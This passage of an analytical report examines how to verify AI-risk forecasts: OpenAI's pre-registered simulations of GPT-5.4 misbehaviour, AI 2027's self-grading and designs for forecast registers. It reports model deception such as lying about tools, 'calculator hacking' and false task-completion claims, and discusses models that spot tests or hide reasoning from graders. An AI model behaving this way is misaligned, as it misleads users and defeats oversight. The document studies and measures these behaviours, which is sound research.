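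The report itself would also do little to show which forecaster was right. The first forecaster gives an adverse report a 53.4% chance and the second gives it 50.5%, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. The final outcome could be much stronger evidence, but only if a qualifying incident happens, because the first forecaster gives that seven times the probability the second does. If none happens, the ratio is only 1.13 in the second forecaster's favour.

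## What happened when OpenAI pre-registered forecasts of its model's misbehaviour?

When a model misbehaves often enough, its developer can check the overall level of a forecast within weeks of release. OpenAI tried this in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model. Its researchers registered expected rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared them with the rates in real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method:

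1. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, in this case GPT-5.2, and remove information that could identify users.
2. They delete the last reply in each conversation and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. A grading model labels the new replies, for example as harassment or as a false claim to have finished a task.
4. The share of replies with each label becomes the forecast, after a small adjustment that prevents forecasts of zero.
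5. After release, the researchers measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the last step used about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March. Eleven of the categories covered content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate and sexual content. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

Simulated conversations have an advantage over most safety tests because models rarely identify them as tests. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost 100% of traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore unlikely to change its behaviour in a simulated conversation.

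### Three versions of the results

The researchers say they filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 was released. But Fortune (2026) reported that the model was already rolling out on 5 March, and OpenAI's safety report on it, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), has the same date. The discrepancy matters little, because the measurement period didn't begin until 12 March.

On 20 April the researchers filed new forecasts from a more realistic simulation, keeping the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and statistical tests. The conversations used to test the forecasts had already taken place, but the researchers say nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. If so, the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. Outsiders have to take the team's word for that, which they wouldn't have to do for a forecast filed before 12 March.

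After seeing the results, the team found two errors in the figures it had registered for the rival forecasts. One made an estimate based on difficult test prompts less accurate. The other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, so the researchers probably weren't looking for a better result, although someone who already knows the outcome can choose which errors to look for.

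The table shows how the changes affected the two main tests. A lower p-value is stronger evidence that simulation was the better method.

| Version | Against "no change" (20 categories) | Against difficult prompts (9 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April forecasts, errors corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

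The last row most accurately shows how well the improved simulation performed. The first row is closest to what OpenAI could have known when it released the model. In that row, the simulation did not clearly beat either alternative, though the results still contain the errors.

The system card implied about 47 replies with prohibited sexual content per 100,000, while the April forecast was 92 and the observed rate was 110. Some of the increase in the forecast came from measurement rather than the simulation, because the figure for GPT-5.2 also rose, from about 60 in the card to 89 in the study.

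### The three hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that simulation would forecast better than assuming every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The researchers scored both methods in each category with a version of the log score, averaged over all replies, and calculated the difference. If the methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researchers therefore reversed the signs in every possible combination and counted how often the average difference favoured simulation at least as much as the actual average did. This happened 66% of the time, so the hypothesis failed.

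Simulation still scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. Its average was worse because some of its misses were large, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate ("no change") | Simulation's forecast | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
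| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did better in the first three rows and worse in the last three. It predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate. But its disadvantage on fabricated facts was slightly larger than its advantage on lying about tools.

The second hypothesis compared simulation with an estimate from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts, which produce far more failures than ordinary use. To convert failures on those prompts into expected rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to data from three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate (p = 0.047). With nine categories there are 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them were at least as favourable as the real result. Two more such combinations would have raised the p-value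 above the usual 0.05 limit. The researchers say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the final correction after seeing the outcomes.

The difficult-prompts estimate was also easy to beat. It predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing, but the observed rate was 11.4. A forecast of "no change" beat it by about 95% as much as simulation did, a figure obtained by subtracting one set of published score differences from the other.

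The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, a new behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit found no new behaviour, which supports the hypothesis only if the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is weak. In a retrospective test, the audit caught the one new behaviour known from earlier releases, but that behaviour was fairly common.

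### Why the other results look better

Other results from the same research look much more impressive. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 pairs from more than one release. Where the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's announcement also gives a median error of 1.5-fold, but omits that the forecasts failed to beat a forecast of no change overall.

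These figures are compatible with the failed test because they measure performance on easier tasks. The correlation is high mainly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.4's conversations, and any method that reflects such differences will do well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the observed rates at 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at 0.87. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

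The 92% comes from a subset defined by which rates turned out to change, so nobody could have picked it out in advance. Choosing large changes also removes the cases where a forecast of "no change" does best. Simulation had the better score in eight of the ten GPT-5.4 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only three of the ten that changed less.

Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. None of the 13 covers any form of deception, including calculator hacking and fabricated facts. Predicting a direction is also easier than predicting a rate. The simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56, but the researchers predicted directions by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so an error common to both cancels out.

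A developer deciding whether to release a model cares most about large increases, so simulation could be useful for predicting them even if its forecasts are less accurate on average. To test this fairly, the researchers could register a prediction such as "these four rates will rise by at least half" and count the false alarms as well as the successes.

### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. A forecast that the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

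To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated models already in use, using those models' own conversations. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for much of the error, especially in the categories where the forecasts were furthest off. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

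That explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, because the behaviour depends on having a working browser and on how the model is told to use it. So a forecast may be low because the model rarely misbehaves, or because it had no chance to misbehave in the simulation. Simulating the old model first helps to distinguish the two. If the simulated rate is much lower than the rate already measured in real use, the developer shouldn't trust a low forecast for the new model.

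### OpenAI as forecaster and judge

OpenAI built GPT-5.4, forecast its behaviour and measured the outcome with its own grading model. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception before release, it will also miss it afterwards, and the forecast will look accurate. The grader also reads the model's written reasoning to identify some deceptive behaviour, so it could miss more if future models learn to hide their intentions.

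The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The forecasts and the outcomes both drew on this kind of user, so the restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the rates may differ for other users. Removing personal details from the conversations can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that this step had caused false positives for fabricated facts.

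None of the 20 categories measures whether an agent exceeds its authorised scope, which is what matters for the example prediction. The method also regenerates only a single reply, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions, each of which changes what it sees next. The researchers tested a version for coding agents on about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to a model, but not that it can predict how often agents cause damage.

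### Later forecasts and public data

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts of this kind. In April it estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. It doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the forecast with GPT-5.5's real conversations. In September OpenAI used simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, not to register a rate and check it after release.

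Outsiders can't repeat the original study without OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the last reply in each with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from real use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, probably because the old conversations contain so little agentic work.

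The work came from OpenAI and relied on its private data to check the estimates, so it isn't an independent replication. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge, and acknowledged that the judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge barely changed the ranking, but the replacement was another OpenAI model. A stronger test would have a different company register forecasts for its own model and let an outside group grade the replies.

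### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

The calculator-hacking forecast implied about 12 cases in 700,000 replies, and the observed rate implies about 246. Two weeks of conversations are more than enough to show that the forecast was wrong. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 93% chance of not appearing in 700,000, and a developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

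*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to estimate risks too rare to count. Researchers estimate the probability that each test question would produce a bad reply, rather than recording whether it did. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as they add questions, and extend that trend to the number of questions a model will face in use.

In an invented example, one question in 100 has at least a 1 in a million chance of producing a dangerous reply, one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, and one in 10,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the highest probability tenfold. If the trend continues, the most dangerous of a million questions will have a 1 in 100 chance, although a test that only counted dangerous replies to 10,000 questions would probably have found none.

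The method's weakness is its assumption that the trend continues. If no question has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, the forecast for a million questions is a hundred times too high. If the test misses an unusual type of question, the forecast could be far too low. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests testing how well the trend fits and adding estimates of uncertainty. It also points out that nobody can build a test set of billions of questions to check the forecast before release, though a developer could keep revising it as real use grows.

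Another approach OpenAI's researchers suggest for future work is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a risky subject and contain all of the failures, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is then 1 in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no failures, but a million from the risky group would contain about ten, and dividing their rate by 100 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which subjects are risky. If a new model comes with a tool that no earlier model had, old conversations may not reveal failures the tool makes possible, however the developer samples them.

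## How should a research programme keep and publish its own record?

OpenAI had 700,000 conversations to check its forecasts against, but most programmes have a few dozen outcomes and judge many of them themselves. Readers therefore need to see what such a programme predicted, when it revised its predictions and who judged the outcomes. The AI 2027 team has graded its scenario in public more than once, and the grade has depended heavily on what the team counted.

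### The AI 2027 grades

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared 15 numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Seven were about computing power. The rest covered benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the leading company's revenue and valuation, and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up AI research. The project estimated a pace for each, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

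OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The project averaged the results by category, got between 58% and 66%, and summarised this as "roughly 65%" of the predicted pace. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

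The project preferred the lower figure because nearly half the predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less central measure of AI progress. That is a fair reason, but readers can't know whether the project would have followed it if it had favoured the higher figure. The project could have removed this doubt by publishing the scenario with a rule for combining the grades.

The coding forecast had a different problem, because the graph the project originally published contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the project's model. The project reported both figures. A register should score the forecast that readers saw and list the corrected one next to it.

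In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure, after removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions. Removing them makes sense for measuring current speed. But it also removed a clear miss, on the programming benchmark where the best score fell short of the predicted 85%, so the August figure is not an updated track record.

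Small differences in the grade noticeably change the project's forecast of when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI. The forecast is mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%.

Uplift (AI's acceleration of its own development) was well behind the scenario's schedule in both gradings. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that uplift was five months ahead of schedule if a new estimate by METR was right.

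Commenters on the AI Futures Project's February post disputed several grades. One asked why predictions about Agent-1, a fictional AI model, counted as mostly correct when no real model could yet handle tasks as long as Agent-1's. Another complained that the scenario never defined how "frequently" companies would update their models. A third objected to the claim that bioweapon capabilities were on track, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The project conceded that its uplift grade was arguably too harsh, because it had overestimated uplift at the start, and even with normal growth, uplift would have fallen short of the scenario.

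These grades measure speed rather than calibration, because the scenario tells one story without giving each event a probability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team included details it thought unlikely, such as the AI's particular goals, which he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. A story made up of the most likely event each month would also mislead readers. It would never include a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%.

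### Does accuracy about capabilities carry over to incidents?

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey, and both it and the AI Futures Project helped write the review. Participants could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
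|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

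The medians were almost exact on two benchmarks and off by 7 to 20 points on the other three. The revenue forecast was far too low. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion. The last column is a limited test of calibration because its 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes, and people's errors in forecasting revenue tend to be correlated.

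The survey questions closest to safety asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, and a change in a company's risk rating isn't an incident.

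Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than incidents because researchers measure them often and publish the results, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Recorded incidents also depend on where companies use AI, which safeguards they install and whether anyone discloses the damage. A forecaster who predicts hacking scores well deserves some trust on whether agents can break into well-defended systems. Predicting an incident also requires estimating how often agents would do so without permission, and how often the victim would lose $10 million.

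A bias in forecasts of AI capabilities isn't a precise guide to the bias in forecasts of harm either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert underestimates AI progress. That is a reason to suspect that the panel's forecasts of harm are too low, but it doesn't justify multiplying them by a fixed amount, because the experts might also be wrong about how dangerous a given level of capability is. AI 2027 overestimated progress in 2025, so no single correction would suit both its forecasts and the panel's.

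### What goes into an entry

A register entry should let a stranger reconstruct the forecast without asking the forecaster. The example prediction's entry might look like this on 30 June 2027. Everything in the entry is invented, including the dates of registration and of the test report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered | 17 December 2026 |
| Wording | In 2027 an AI agent acting outside its authorised scope causes at least $10 million of damage to a third party, publicly confirmed by 30 June 2028 |
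| Criteria | Direct damage from one incident; confirmed by a court, a government agency or the operator; anything unproven by the deadline means No |
| First probability | 13.4% |
| Reasons | No qualifying incident from 2024 to 2026; Poisson rate with Jeffreys prior. An estimate from comparable cases gave 1.9% |
| Likelihood ratios stated in advance | Adverse test report: 1.5. Clean report: 0.5 |
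| Revision, 31 December 2026 | 18.8%, after an adverse test report |
| Revision, 30 June 2027 | 14.6%, after six months without a qualifying incident, assuming that half of any incidents so far would be public |
| Status | Open, strengthened |
| Outcome | Blank until the judge rules |
| Judge | A named outsider, with a second judge and a tie-breaker for disputes |
| Forecasts to score | Those standing on 17 December 2026 and 1 January 2027 |

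The status is still "strengthened" in June even though the probability has fallen since January. Without the adverse report, six quiet months would have lowered the original 13.4% to 10.3%, so the report is still keeping the forecast about four points higher.

A register should record the reasons for a revision as carefully as the new number. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) sets a useful example. It lists the reasons Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028: a new version of METR's task measurements, results from three more models, a shorter estimate of the time AI's abilities take to double, and a lower estimate of the ability needed to automate coding. Kokotajlo lowered that last estimate because a new model had impressed him. A register should mark such a change as a new assumption, so that readers can reject it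 and keep the rest of the update.

Recorded outcomes can change too. After publishing its review, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% and added a note saying so. When a judge's ruling changes, a programme should likewise keep the old ruling visible and give the date and reason for the new one.

### Which forecast should count?

A forecaster who revises a probability several times has several forecasts that could be scored. The table gives the log penalty for each choice in the example. The middle column assumes that the deadline passes without an incident, and the right-hand column assumes that the operator confirms an incident on 1 October 2027.

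| Forecast scored | Penalty if No | Penalty if Yes |
|---|---|---|
| First (13.4%) | 0.144 | 2.01 |
| Standing on 1 January 2027 (18.8%) | 0.208 | 1.67 |
| Last before the question closes (14.6%) | 0.158 | 1.92 |
| Time-weighted average of the penalties | 0.174 | 1.77 |

A forecaster who could choose which forecast counts after the question resolved would pick the first one if the answer was No and the January one if it was Yes. Fixing the choice at registration prevents this, but forecasters can still plan around each rule to look more accurate than they are.

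Scoring only the first forecast rewards people for registering late, when they know more, while scoring only the last rewards them for following the news. Someone could say 40% throughout 2027, drop to 1% the day before the deadline if no incident had occurred, and get a nearly perfect score. If a company's lawyers leaked news of an incident before the official announcement, a forecaster could raise their forecast to 95% before the announcement came.

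Averaging the penalty over time reduces the advantage of a last-minute change, but it also gives credit for days when the outcome is easy to predict. The example prediction stays open for six months after 2027 ends, and the chance that an undisclosed incident will still emerge shrinks over that period. A forecaster who said 40% for all of 2027 and 1% for the following six months would have an average penalty of 0.34, a third lower than the 0.51 for 2027 alone.

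A programme should choose one or two dates in advance and score the forecast that stands on each. In the example, 1 January 2027 is a sensible main date because the prediction period is about to begin. Scoring the registration forecast separately shows whether the December revision helped. Programmes comparing several forecasters should use the same dates for all of them.

The FrontierMath forecasts in Epoch AI's review show how much timing can matter. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Combining the two groups gave an almost perfect overall median of 40%.

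A programme can also have several forecasts at once. AI 2027 depicted a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Lifland's forecasting model gave a median of December 2028, and his personal median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate than the model's. All three dates have a legitimate purpose, but the project could later point to whichever was closest unless it names its official forecast beforehand.

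The dates differ partly because a long story is hard to revise. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later. A register is easier to update because changing a number takes only a minute.

### Checks on a programme that grades itself

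The easiest way to build an impressive record is to predict things that are almost certain. The AI Futures Project admitted that one passage it graded as correct, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it published its scenario. If ten difficult forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, adding thirty successful forecasts made at 99% improves the average to 0.06.

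Comparing the score with a baseline guards against this, because the baseline would also have given the thirty easy events a high probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses another good method. In each of five subjects, including mathematics and video games, it makes an easier prediction with about an 80% chance of coming true and a harder one with about 20%. An outsider could also choose some of the questions.

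Programmes also tend to judge their own predictions leniently, sometimes without realising it. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project listed this as a potential counterexample but left it undecided, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and users had prompted some of Grok's. An outside judge applying rules registered beforehand would have had to answer Yes or No.

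State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades its own forecasts but warns readers to be suspicious of the partial successes. The warning is honest but leaves the checking to readers. A judge who doesn't know what probability the programme gave has less opportunity to be generous. *Hurtling through 2026* delegated much of the judging to two AI models, Fable and Sol. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it would be a poor choice for a prediction about misconduct by those models or the companies that make them.

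Old predictions can disappear from the record unintentionally, for example when a team starts a new list. Giving every prediction a permanent number makes this easy to spot. Each annual report should state how many predictions the programme has registered and how many are open, confirmed, failed or cancelled. These four figures must add up to the total. The programme should also give a reason for each cancellation. The AI Digest survey had to cancel its fourth question about OpenAI's risk ratings because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. The survey had no control over this, but readers ought to know if many cancelled predictions had looked likely to fail.

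The hardest bias to remove is the programme's interest in its own theory. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in their August update that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland looked at the output of one simplified model first. Kokotajlo was then somewhat encouraged that three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if he had registered his inputs before anyone ran the models, or if someone who doubted the theory had chosen them.

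A programme can pay a sceptic to register their own probabilities and likelihood ratios for the programme's questions. If the sceptic's forecasts score better over several years, the programme will have to publish that result in its own register. Epoch AI's review includes a rough version of this comparison, in which people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later (p = 0.39).

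Attachment to a theory can also make forecasters slow to revise their forecasts. After the November update, the blogger thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters were only then making revisions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements should have prompted months earlier. Stating likelihood ratios in advance lets readers spot this kind of delay. If the register gives an adverse report a ratio of 1.5, readers can check whether the forecaster updated after such a report appeared.

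### Warnings that prevent the incident

A safety forecaster's record may become less reliable as the forecaster gets better at persuading people. Suppose the example prediction stands at 18.8% and several large companies respond by requiring a person to approve every big payment an agent makes. If no $10 million loss follows, the prediction fails, even though the warning may have been accurate and useful.

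More invented figures show the problem. The forecaster believes there is a 22% chance of a qualifying incident if companies don't require approval and a 6% chance if they do. Before publication, there is a 20% chance that they will. The overall probability is

$$0.8 \times 22\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 18.8\%$$

If publishing the forecast raises the chance of approval rules to 70%, the probability falls to

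$$0.3 \times 22\% + 0.7 \times 6\% = 10.8\%$$

The forecaster could try to allow for the reaction by publishing 10.8% instead. But if companies act only when the published figure is above 15%, they will ignore 10.8% and the true probability will return to 18.8%. No published figure is right in that case, because any figure up to 15% is too low and any higher figure is too high.

Publishing a prediction can also make it more likely to come true. A well-known forecast may lead journalists and courts to look harder for losses caused by agents, which makes public confirmation more likely.

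Conditional wording solves part of the problem. The forecaster registers both forecasts, 22% if companies don't take the advice and 6% if they do, and the judge scores the one whose condition comes true. The warning changes which forecast gets scored but need not make either of them wrong. If the forecaster registered only the 22%, the judge would have nothing to score whenever companies took the advice.

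A judge has to be able to check the condition. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes their reasoning clearer, but some company will always have delayed something, so a defender of the forecast could blame almost any miss on a slowdown. A condition such as "No US law limiting the size of training runs is in force on 1 January 2028" would be much easier to judge.

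Splitting a forecast also leaves fewer outcomes for each condition, and the register probably has too few already. The difference between 22% and 6% may overstate the effect of the approval rules, since companies that adopt them may be more careful in other ways.

To keep a forecast from influencing events, a programme could at first publish only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that lets readers check later that the text hasn't changed, and reveal the forecast after the deadline. This suits forecasts that might suggest methods to attackers. But it would defeat the purpose of a safety programme to withhold a warning that could prevent serious harm just to get a cleaner test of calibration.

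If a programme warns of an incident and it doesn't happen, the programme should record a No, even if it is tempted to claim that the warning worked. To test that claim, it can register a second prediction alongside the first, for example that companies will report at least twenty large unauthorised payments stopped by the new approval rules. If they do, the programme has some evidence that the danger was real and that the precaution helped. If agents never attempt such a payment, the original 22% estimate was probably too high.
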